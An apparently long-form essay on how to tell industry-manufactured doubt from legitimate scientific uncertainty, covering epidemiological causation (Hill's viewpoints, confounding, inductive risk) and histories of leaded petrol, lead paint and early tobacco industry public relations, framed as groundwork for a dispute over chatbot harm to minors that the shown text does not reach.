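# Telling strategic doubt from honest scientific uncertainty: tobacco, lead, opioids and the dispute over chatbot harm to minors

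## What it takes to show that a product causes harm

Companies accused of selling a harmful product often reply that the evidence does not show that the product causes the harm. Makers of leaded petrol said this, then makers of cigarettes, then makers of opioid painkillers. Chatbot companies now give the same reply to parents and lawmakers who say that chatbots have harmed children and teenagers. In some disputes the reply was an honest and correct account of the science, and the product turned out not to cause the harm. In others the company had reason to know better and repeated the reply to keep the product on sale. Because the reply is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires looking at what the science could show at the time and how the company behaved.

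### Strategic doubt and legitimate uncertainty

Strategic doubt, also called manufactured doubt, is doubt about a harm that someone spreads to protect an interest, disregarding what they know or could readily find out. Legitimate uncertainty is what competent researchers with no stake in the answer still do not know after looking at the evidence. Strategic doubt concerns a speaker's conduct and legitimate uncertainty concerns the state of knowledge, so both can be present at once, as when a company exploits a real gap in the science.

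Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta and a think tank that disputed climate science. They listed 28 tactics and defined manufactured doubt as the "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts" and research findings to serve an agenda, often a profitable one. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on intent. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that nobody can always determine the intent behind an organisation's actions, and that their own judgements depended on how they read their sources. Some of the tactics also have honest uses, since a health campaigner with strong evidence may exaggerate or hold a one-sided conference. Their five cases were persuasive because of legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over documents, so an industry whose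 files are still closed may look more honest than it is.

De Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, is more hopeful about establishing intent. He thinks it is hard but not impossible, given detailed descriptions of what people did and, in some cases, their internal documents. He also warns that a conflict of interest does not by itself disqualify a result. The word "deliberate" raises a further difficulty, because a firm that takes care never to run a study that might embarrass it has altered no facts and misrepresented nothing it knows. The definition of strategic doubt includes "or could readily find out" to cover such firms.

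### Association and cause

Most evidence about harmful products comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in whole populations. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), written for US judges, explains that researchers may not ethically experiment on people with substances they suspect are toxic. Instead, they compare people who happened to use a product with people who did not. So when a company says that no randomised trial (an experiment in which chance decides who gets the product) has proved the harm, the claim is often true, but running that trial would have been unethical. Researchers can, however, run trials of products they expect to do good, and they can ask randomly chosen users to stop using a product.

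An observational comparison yields an association, meaning that two things occur together more often than we would expect if they were unrelated. Green, Freedman and Gordis's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011), an earlier chapter for the same judges, gives three ways an association can mislead. (Much of the chapter survives in the 2025 edition, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a lawyer's critical blog post.) The association may be due to chance in sampling. It may come from bias in how researchers gathered the data. For example, parents of a sick child search their memories harder than parents of a healthy one, so they report more exposures even when the real exposures were the same. Or it may come from a confounder, a third factor that is associated with both the exposure and the harm and makes one look like the cause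 of the other. Age is the confounder when people with grey hair die at a higher rate than other people.

Green and colleagues work through an invented example in which researchers follow 1,210 people for 20 years to see whether heavy drinkers get emphysema, a lung disease, more often than others.

| | Heavy drinkers with emphysema | Others with emphysema | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51 of 739 (6.9%) | 16 of 471 (3.4%) | 2.0 |
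| Smokers only | 48 of 592 (8.1%) | 9 of 111 (8.1%) | 1.0 |
| Non-smokers only | 3 of 147 (2.0%) | 7 of 360 (1.9%) | 1.0 |

Drinkers have about twice the risk of non-drinkers, but only because more of them smoke (80%, against 24% of non-drinkers). Among smokers, drinkers have no higher risk than non-drinkers, and the same is true among non-smokers. (The published table lists 41 cases among drinkers, but this is a misprint, since the subgroups add up to 51.)

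In the table, smoking multiplies the risk of emphysema by about four, so confounding by smoking could make drinkers' risk at most four times that of non-drinkers, even if every drinker smoked and no non-drinker did. This limit on what a confounder can do made the case against cigarettes so strong. In the 1950s the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. A hidden factor could explain this away only if it multiplied the risk at least tenfold and almost always accompanied smoking. Green and colleagues note that some people raised the mere possibility of such a factor to undermine the smoking studies, and that others helped them without realising it. Doubt about confounding is reasonable when a confounder strong enough to explain the result is plausible,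 as it often is when a product seems to raise a risk by only a third.

Another problem is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect comes first. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, asked "which is the cart and which the horse?" A diet may bring on a disease, or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat. Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems built for a continuing personal relationship. Spending hours with one may make a teenager isolated, isolation may have led the teenager to the chatbot, or both may be true. Psychological research on young people often faces this problem. *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health*, a review on a much less contentious subject, treats influence in both directions as likely, along with confounding by a wide range of personal and social factors.

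Showing that a product can cause a kind of harm in people (general causation) does not show that it caused the harm in a particular person (specific causation). Epidemiology answers the general question. Green and colleagues place the specific question beyond its limits, although US courts have a body of precedent for using probabilities to decide it. If a product multiplies a risk by ten, about nine in ten cases among its users would not have happened without it, so the chance that it caused any one user's illness is roughly 90%, provided that the user resembles the people in the studies. If the product doubles the risk, the chance is 50%, and if it multiplies the risk by 1.5, the chance is one in three. A company can emphasize that nobody can prove cigarettes caused a particular man's cancer. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer.

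### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill's 1965 lecture is still the usual starting point for judging whether an association is causal. He offered nine viewpoints from which to examine the association.

| Viewpoint | What to ask | Hill's example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much commoner is the harm among the exposed? | Lung cancer deaths are nine to ten times as frequent in smokers |
| Consistency | Do different researchers, places and methods agree? | 36 inquiries into smoking and lung cancer |
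| Specificity | Does the link hold for particular people and particular diseases? | Useful where present; its absence settles little |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Matters most in diseases that develop slowly |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Lung cancer deaths rise with cigarettes per day |
| Plausibility | Is there a known mechanism? | Depends on "the biological knowledge of the day" |
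| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit the known facts of the disease? | Smoking and lung cancer rose over the same generation |
| Experiment | Does the harm fall when people remove the exposure? | Potentially the strongest support of all |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy would do |

Hill insisted that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable for concluding that one thing causes another. His best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, when one death would have been expected from national rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one death would have been expected. Hill saw no difficulty in calling this a grave industrial hazard, even though nobody had identified the chemical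 responsible and he knew of no similar investigation.

Epidemiologists have since revised Hill's list. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, treat temporality as necessary, since a cause has to precede its effect. (*Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a recent review, says Hill himself required it, but he treated none of his viewpoints as necessary.) They trust a gradient less than he did, because a confounder can easily produce one, and they find little use for coherence or analogy. These disagreements are about how much weight each viewpoint deserves, and they don't support a company that picks one viewpoint, such as a known mechanism, and refuses to discuss causation until someone supplies it.

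Hill ended by warning that although all scientific work is incomplete, this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have" or to put off the action that knowledge seems to demand.

### How much proof is enough

Hill also thought the evidence needed for action should depend on how much the action would burden people. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. He would change an industrial oil on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, or fuels and foods they liked, though that did not mean "crossing every 't', and swords with every critic, before we act".

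The probability of harm that justifies acting depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that a product causes a harm, *M* the loss from missing a real harm, and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *M* and acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, so acting is better once *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 10% if a missed harm is nine times worse. The company bears most of the losses from false alarms and users bear the losses from missed harms, so each side has an honest reason to prefer a different threshold.

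Hill kept this reasoning out of the science. He held that a scientist should judge the evidence on its merits, whatever the consequences. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had already argued that the two cannot be separated. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

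The obvious objection is that scientists need only report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His answer is ingenious but not very convincing. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to attack his argument, but offers a new defense of its conclusion, that scientists make value judgments, for scientists who advise governments.

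Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists take such risks long before they have a probability to report. Her example is a study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978. A pathologist re-read the microscope slides of the female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The tumour counts differed each time. The seven used a new classification scheme meant to make the readings clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote. Pathologists will miss cancers if they call every borderline slide harmless, and raise false alarms if they call them all malignant. How they classify these slides also affects policy, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

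Douglas argues that values may help decide which error is worse but cannot replace evidence, and she rules out "the seeing of something because one wants to see it". A company that wants more proof before it accepts an expensive rule is stating a preference between errors, and others can dispute that preference. Inductive risk does not justify describing the evidence as weaker than the company knows it to be.

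Institutions use different thresholds. Academic journals commonly look for a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty, a cutoff based only on custom. It guards against false alarms but is a poor test of safety. Hill complained that people far too often deduce "no difference" from "no significant difference", and Douglas points out that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an extra cancer in one animal out of a hundred.

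A regulator tries to prevent future harm to a population and can act before anyone has identified a victim. For chemicals that damage DNA, Douglas reports, US agencies draw the line at a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, which is far too small for a study of people to detect, so they extrapolate from animals. Regulators also tend to weigh all the evidence together. *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, from the European Union's food safety authority (EFSA), treats Hill's viewpoints as guidelines for doing this rather than a checklist. The burden of proof also varies by product. The maker of a new medicine must show that it is safe before selling it, while most consumer products can go on sale without that proof.

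A civil court decides whether a product harmed a particular plaintiff. In the United States, the plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not can cause the harm and more likely than not did so in this case, using experts whose methods the judge finds reliable under the rule from the *Daubert* case of 1993. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, a threshold that treats wrongly holding a company liable and wrongly denying a plaintiff compensation as equally bad. The same evidence can therefore justify a regulator's warning but be too weak to win a lawsuit, so a claim that the evidence does not show harm is unclear unless the speaker says whose standard they are using.

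To judge how much of the doubt about chatbots and minors is strategic, it is best to begin with lead, cigarettes and opioids, because internal papers have come out and anyone can compare what a company knew with what it said. Products that critics wrongly accused come next, since conduct that is just as common among innocent companies is not evidence of strategic doubt. Comparing the two groups makes it possible to identify eight markers, which are features of conduct more common where doubt is strategic than where it is honest, and to judge how much each one proves. Social media companies, which have faced similar accusations over teenagers, are the nearest precedent. The final subject is chatbots, including what researchers know about harm to minors, who pays for the research, what proof the companies demand, what the lawsuits have revealed, and how chatbots differ from cigarettes.

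## Lead in petrol and paint, 1922 to 1994

Physicians knew lead was a poison long before anyone put it in petrol. They had seen it harm painters, printers and battery workers, and they knew it builds up in the body. But in the early 1920s nobody knew whether the small amounts in car exhaust would hurt people in the street. The dispute over leaded petrol therefore began with legitimate uncertainty, and for the next forty years the manufacturers paid for most of the research that could have resolved it.

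### How leaded petrol went on sale

In December 1921 researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried a liquid called tetraethyl lead in a test engine, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. The additive stopped "knock", the rattle of fuel burning too fast under high compression, which allowed more powerful and efficient engines. The company called the new fuel Ethyl, and the word "lead" did not appear on the label.

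Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, a history based on government archives, quote a chemist who told the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that the lead additive was "a serious menace to the public health". One official there wanted experiments, but another replied that they might take a year and recommended relying on the industry for data. That December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont, which was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered the public's health. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer behind the discovery, answered that the question had received very serious consideration but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales began on 1 February 1923.

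Midgley gave an assurance that nobody had tested, about a substance that everyone knew was poisonous, rather than hiding a known danger to the public.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. Under the first contract, in September 1923, the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had the right to see manuscripts for comment and criticism. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, newly formed by General Motors to sell the additive, obtained the right of "approval" as well. The Bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters, in case the letters leaked.

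In late October 1924 five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Reporters soon found earlier deaths at the Dayton and DuPont plants. Speakers at a conference the next year put the total between 11 and 15, while Kovarik counts at least 17 in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*. A Standard Oil supervisor said the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Midgley said they had ignored warnings, but the local prosecutor was satisfied that many of them had not known the danger. Midgley also washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

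The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings, which cleared the exhaust, the day after the fifth man died. Critics at Harvard and Yale attacked both the methods and the funding. In reply the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. Its author was Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official who sat on the journal's editorial committee and was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Readers knew neither fact. Rosner (2026), in *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us*, recalls that the journal published an apologetic editorial sixty years later, after he and Markowitz had found the letters. (Rosner also testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead.)

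### The conference of 1925

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records what they said almost word for word.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, made the most quantitative case against leaded petrol. He estimated exposure from his earlier measurements of carbon monoxide in New York streets and garages, and from roughly how much lead an engine would emit per litre of carbon monoxide. If all the lead left the exhaust pipe, a man in a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram in ten hours, and a garage worker about two and a half milligrams. One published estimate put the daily dose that would almost certainly cause poisoning at one milligram. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's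 leading authority on industrial lead, said that a factory could control its own conditions and asked how anyone would control a whole country.

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said that "not fears but facts" must decide its future. He said the only answer in good conscience was to go on, because abandoning the product on a suspicion would be an unheard-of blunder. Industry executives also claimed that there was no alternative to lead, which *Ethyl lead gas history* calls false. The corporation's own president, Charles Kettering, told the conference that alcohols and some other fuels ran at high compression without knock, though he did not think they were a solution for most of the petrol supply.

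The doubters included people with no evident stake. Detroit's health commissioner had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the concentrated additive for an average of eleven months. Most had spilled it on themselves, but he had found no serious illness. He urged more research but saw no ground for a ban, and many others in the room agreed.

Cumming appointed a committee of seven academics and health officials, who had about seven months to do the work. They compared 252 men in southern Ohio, where the fuel had been on sale longest. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the groups as drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, similar men who did not, and 61 factory workers with a known exposure to lead dust, who were included to check that the tests could detect an effect. The design was sensible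 for finding lead poisoning in adult men within two or three years, but it could not show the effects on children or of a lifetime's exposure.

In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, committee members Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that it was regulated. They added that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to poisoning, or to chronic disease in susceptible people, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They wanted Congress to fund it under the Surgeon General's supervision, but the Public Health Service never continued the investigation. Sales resumed in 1926, and newspapers reported that leaded petrol had a clean bill of health.

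### Kehoe's rule

In 1924 General Motors had hired Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate the poisonings at its plant. At the conference he promised that if anyone showed "an actual danger to the public", the company would stop distributing the fuel "from that moment". He said that until then nobody should discard something so useful on the basis of opinions. The historian Alan Loeb named this the Kehoe rule, under which lead in petrol counts as safe until someone demonstrates harm.

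The rule sounds like ordinary respect for evidence, and Kehoe supported it with a theory of how the body deals with lead. He held that lead occurs naturally in soil, plants and animals, so everyone has always absorbed some, and that the body excretes about as much as it takes in. He also thought that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood for young children. If all this is right, exhaust adds a little lead to an amount the body already handles, and it makes sense to ask the critics for proof.

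*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) explains why the rule suited the company whatever the truth was. If leaded petrol was harmless, selling it would hurt nobody, and if it was harmful, proving this would take decades, during which the public would bear the harm. The rule demands near certainty before action, however large the loss from a missed harm. It also makes proof depend on people being exposed. When some delegates wanted sales to stop during the committee's inquiry, Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene objected that there would then be no exposed people to study.

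It was never clear what would count as proof. Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so harm too slight for a doctor to diagnose did not count. In 1975 J. F. Cole, a defender of lead, could still write that the search for a factual basis for the claims against it had produced "nothing of substance". He also complained that those who wanted proof of safety had not defined proof. He was right about the definition, but the rule he was defending did not define proof either.

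### One laboratory for forty years

The companies built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory for Kehoe at the university. They paid most of his research costs and all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. The Public Health Service helped to create this arrangement by accepting Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for further studies, and by doing none of its own.

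Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was at that time "the only source of new information on this subject", and in 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that it had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with funding from the makers and distributors of the additive. Critics who doubted his figures therefore had few others to compare them with. The additive used more than 100,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1950s, and American petrol alone contained 270,000 tons by the early 1970s.

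None of this shows that Kehoe's errors were insincere, and at the 1925 conference he called his own human data inconclusive. But his idea of a natural level of lead had problems from the start, which would have given an independent laboratory good reason to check it.

Kehoe had painted leaded petrol on guinea pigs and compared them with untreated animals. Both groups contained the same amount of lead. He found that dust from cases of returned additive cans stored in the same room had reached all the animals, and admitted that the experiment was spoiled. He then tested men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said leaded petrol had never been on sale. Ten men with no known exposure excreted about as much lead as ten who had handled the additive. Kehoe eventually concluded that lead was a normal constituent of the body. Joseph Aub of Harvard told the conference that he could not reproduce Kehoe's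 result. He had analysed bone from 26 amputations and found stored lead in only seven, most of them from people who turned out to have been exposed to lead before. Howard Haggard of Yale thought that Kehoe's result, if correct, was alarming, since it meant that everyone was already exposed.

### Patterson's measurements

The dispute over whether the lead was natural or came from contamination went unresolved for four decades. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident and settled it. While measuring lead isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights, to work out the age of the Earth, he found far more lead in his chemicals, soil and ice than theory allowed.

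He began by removing the contamination from his own work, filtering the laboratory's air, putting the staff in gowns and masks, and purifying the water and reagents. Other laboratories had not done this, so lead from their air and glassware had raised all their readings, including those from supposedly clean samples.

Patterson next distinguished the "typical" level of lead, which most people had at the time, from the "natural" level, which people had before mining and smelting. The word "normal" had been used for both. Kehoe had measured the typical level and treated it as natural.

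*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes two comparison groups that Kehoe used, both of which had been exposed to lead. The first was workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive but worked in the same buildings as those who did. When critics objected, Kehoe went to a farming village in Mexico, far from any traffic, and found lead in the villagers too. They cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe had detected in the dishes and dismissed. Because he treated the lead in these groups as natural, his comparisons could only show the effect of having more lead than people who already had a good deal of it.

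Patterson therefore needed samples that industrial lead could not have reached. He estimated the natural level from the chemistry of rocks and oceans, and over the years added measurements from mummies older than the Iron Age, tuna from the deep Pacific and datable layers of Greenland ice. In his 1965 paper he estimated that people's bodies held up to 100 times as much lead as those of preindustrial people. Caltech quotes his conclusion that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He put the natural concentration of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, while city air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much.

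These measurements refuted the claim that ordinary lead levels were natural, but they did not show that those levels were harmful, so Patterson's phrase "severe chronic lead insult" went further than his data. He still had a good argument for suspecting harm. The body usually responds to a poison by degrees, so classical lead poisoning was probably the far end of a range of effects. Humans had also been smelting for only a few thousand years, which is too short a time for them to have adapted.

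Kehoe, a reviewer of Patterson's 1965 paper, advised the journal to publish it so that Patterson could display his faults. At the Senate hearings the next year, he said there was "not the slightest evidence" that people were taking in more lead from traffic. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether he was certain, Kehoe replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen. Patterson showed that other measurements of the city's air had risen, and Needleman notes that Kehoe's early samples came from industrial sites more often than his later ones.

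Patterson said that men from the Ethyl Corporation had visited him and offered research money that would "yield results favorable to their cause". After he refused, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, did not renew his contracts, and some of his university's trustees tried to have him dismissed. This account comes from a 1992 letter from Patterson to Needleman, who was by then in conflict with the industry himself. The order of events suggests but does not establish that Patterson's refusal caused what followed.

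In 1970 the government commissioned a review of airborne lead from the National Research Council. The organisers left Patterson out, made scientists from DuPont and Ethyl consultants, and gave them parts of the report to draft. American petrol lost nearly all its lead between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. Average blood lead fell by more than 75%, according to Type Investigations (2000). The fall was something like Hill's "experiment", and it showed how much of the lead in people's blood had come from petrol.

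### Paint and the blame for it

Children were also exposed to lead in paint, and doctors had much earlier warnings of that danger. Australian doctors traced children's lead poisoning to house paint in 1904, and American physicians reported in 1914 that a child had died from chewing painted crib rails. An international convention of 1921 restricted white lead pigment in indoor painting, but the United States did not join it.

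American makers went on promoting the pigment to families. The National Lead Company, which sold the Dutch Boy brand, gave away children's painting books, including *The Dutch Boy's Lead Party* (1923). Its advertisements showed children in freshly painted nurseries. In the late 1930s the Lead Industries Association, the trade body, ran a national campaign for white lead paint. Makers began to limit lead in indoor paint only in the 1950s, and the federal government banned it from household paint in 1978.

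As cases in poor city districts accumulated, the association blamed the families. Its director of health and safety, Manfred Bowditch, wrote in the 1950s that the only real remedy was to educate "a relatively ineducable category of parents", and called poisoning mainly a problem of slums. He was partly right about housing, because old paint is most dangerous when it flakes, and landlords who let it flake were at fault. But toddlers could eat lead paint only because companies had made it and sold it for use in homes, which the association had encouraged.

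American courts have disagreed about the companies' responsibility. Rhode Island's highest court threw out a verdict against paint makers in 2008, ruling that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it did harm. In California, judges found that three companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use knowing that it was dangerous to children, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

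### Needleman's study of children's teeth

By the 1970s it was widely accepted that high doses of lead damage children's brains. It was less clear whether lead had also harmed children who had never seemed ill. Blood tests could not answer this well, because lead stays in the blood for only a few weeks, whereas it stays in bone and teeth for years. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist then at Harvard, saw that milk teeth, which children shed naturally, would preserve a record of their exposure.

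He and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,300 first- and second-grade pupils, roughly 70% of those they approached, in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns near Boston. They measured the lead in the dentine, the layer under the enamel. They then chose children from the two ends of the range and, after exclusions, gave a long series of tests to 58 with high lead and 100 with low lead. The testers did not know which group a child belonged to. The researchers also recorded 39 other facts about the children and their families, and adjusted for those that differed, such as the mother's education and the parents' IQ.

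The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. The high-lead children had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the low-lead children. They also did worse on tests of attention and language. Teachers, who rated 2,146 pupils without knowing their lead levels, reported more distraction and disorder at each higher level.

A loss of 4.5 IQ points would be hard to notice in any one child. But IQ scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so if everyone's score fell by that much, the share of people below 70 would nearly double, from 2.3% to 4.5%.

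Several criticisms had merit. The researchers had excluded many children, which can bias a comparison. They had not adjusted properly for age. They had run many tests, so some differences could have arisen by chance. They had no direct measure of how much attention and stimulation children got at home, an obvious confounder because poor families live in older housing with more lead. Reverse causation was also possible, since children with delayed development may keep putting things in their mouths for longer.

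In 1983 an expert panel for the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that Needleman's study neither supported nor refuted the claim that low doses of lead cause harm. It reached the same conclusion about a study by his most persistent critic, Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University. Needleman reanalysed his data with age included and reported in 1985 that the deficit remained. The agency then accepted the finding. Up to this point the dispute looked like science working as it should, since critics had raised fair objections and Needleman had answered them.

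### The misconduct complaint of 1991

In 1990 the US Justice Department was suing mining and smelting companies to make them pay for cleaning up lead waste at Midvale, Utah. Needleman was to testify for the government. The companies hired Ernhart, whose research had received money from the lead industry, and Sandra Scarr, a psychologist at the University of Virginia. As expert witnesses for the defence, they were able to examine Needleman's records at the University of Pittsburgh, where he now worked. The case settled before trial. In 1991 Scarr and Ernhart complained to the National Institutes of Health office that dealt with scientific misconduct. They alleged that Needleman had chosen which children and which variables to include to produce the result he wanted.

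The university's first inquiry found no evidence of fabrication but did not rule out misconduct, and recommended a full investigation. Needleman insisted on a public hearing, and in April 1992 the university held one where he and his accusers questioned each other. The hearing board cleared him of misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity reached the same conclusion in 1994, though it found errors in the 1979 paper, and the journal published a correction that year.

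Scarr and Ernhart said they had only done what scientists should do when they see something wrong. The correction shows that they were partly right, and their ties to the industry do not settle the matter. But the complaint turned a dispute about method into a charge of dishonesty, which counts against it. The 1983 panel had already examined the exclusions and the choice of variables, and by 1991 studies of other children had produced similar results. A rebuttal of the findings would have had to address those studies, but the complaint left Needleman defending himself for about three years.

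### The later check

The best way to deal with reverse causation and the quality of the home was to follow children from birth, measuring their blood lead repeatedly and visiting their families. Several research groups did this in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, including Needleman, pooled the original data from seven such studies, covering 1,333 children in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Kosovo. They adjusted for the home environment, the mother's IQ and education, and birth weight.

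| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | Estimated loss of IQ points |
|---|---|
| From 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 |
| From 10 to 20 | 1.9 |
| From 20 to 30 | 1.1 |

More than half of the IQ loss occurred below 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the US health authorities' level of concern. There was no sign of a safe threshold, which Kehoe had put at about 80. One of the seven studies was Ernhart's own, from Cleveland. Researchers who rechecked the pooled data in 2013 found some errors, but the association at low levels remained. Observational studies cannot exclude every confounder, and the number of IQ points lost is less certain than the direction of the effect. But a confounder that explained the association would have to work the same way in Boston, Mexico City and an Australian smelting town, which is unlikely.

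### Four markers in the record

The history of lead supplies four of the eight markers of strategic doubt. The first is impossible proof, a demand for evidence that nobody can obtain, or that a company renews each time someone meets it. Kehoe's rule was such a demand because its supporters never said what would satisfy it. The second is control of the data, when the accused party holds the information that would settle the question and limits access to it, as the Ethyl Corporation did with its right of approval over the Bureau of Mines. The third is shifted blame, which attributes the harm to users, parents or some other cause so that nobody examines the product. Lead companies blamed refinery workers first, then the parents of poisoned children. The fourth is attacks on researchers, which threaten critics' standing or livelihood instead of answering their findings. Patterson's lost contracts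 are an uncertain example, and the complaint against Needleman is a clearer one, although some of its criticism was sound.

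## Cigarettes, 1953 to 2006

How far Kehoe believed his own theory of lead is still a matter of inference. Less inference is needed about the cigarette manufacturers, because leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of their internal papers public.

### The evidence by the end of 1953

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* identifies a 1939 paper by the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey as the first important one to link smoking with lung cancer. Large studies followed in 1950. Doll and Hill questioned 649 men with lung cancer and 649 men of similar age in hospital with other illnesses. Only two of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. American researchers reported similar results that year.

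Studies of this kind start with people who are already ill and ask about their past, so they depend on memory and on a well-chosen comparison group. It is more reliable to follow healthy smokers and non-smokers and record who dies. Two studies of that type had begun by 1953, but neither had reported results. In November 1953 a panel of statisticians told the British Ministry of Health that the association was real and that there was a strong presumption that it was causal. The ministry did not publish this advice.

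A cruder experiment alarmed the companies. In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that 44% of the mice they had painted with tar from cigarette smoke developed skin cancer. Mouse skin is a poor substitute for a human lung, but the result was easy to explain in a newspaper, and cigarette sales were already falling.

In 1953, a careful scientist could still ask for more evidence. Kessler (2006), the federal judge's ruling against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, held that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists reached a consensus only with the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. The companies could therefore have been honestly uncertain in 1953, and the case against them depends on what they did with that uncertainty.

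### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

In mid-December 1953 (accounts give the 14th or the 15th) Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought his fellow chief executives together at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton there, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on a University of Bath website that monitors the industry. Only one of the major companies stayed away, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, and a Hill & Knowlton memo of 24 December called the matter "a serious problem of public relations". The firm already worked for the steel, oil and aircraft industries, as Brandt (2007), in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, recounts. (Brandt, a Harvard historian, was also an expert witness for the government in Kessler's court.)

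John Hill, who ran the firm, advised the executives to sponsor science instead of shunning it. Denying the danger would force smokers to choose between the companies' word and the doctors'. By paying for research, the companies could present themselves as partners in an unfinished inquiry and always have a reason to wait for the next result.

They announced this in January 1954 in a full-page advertisement headed *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*. It ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached about 43 million people, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares how tobacco and technology companies have funded universities. The signatories accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility", said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

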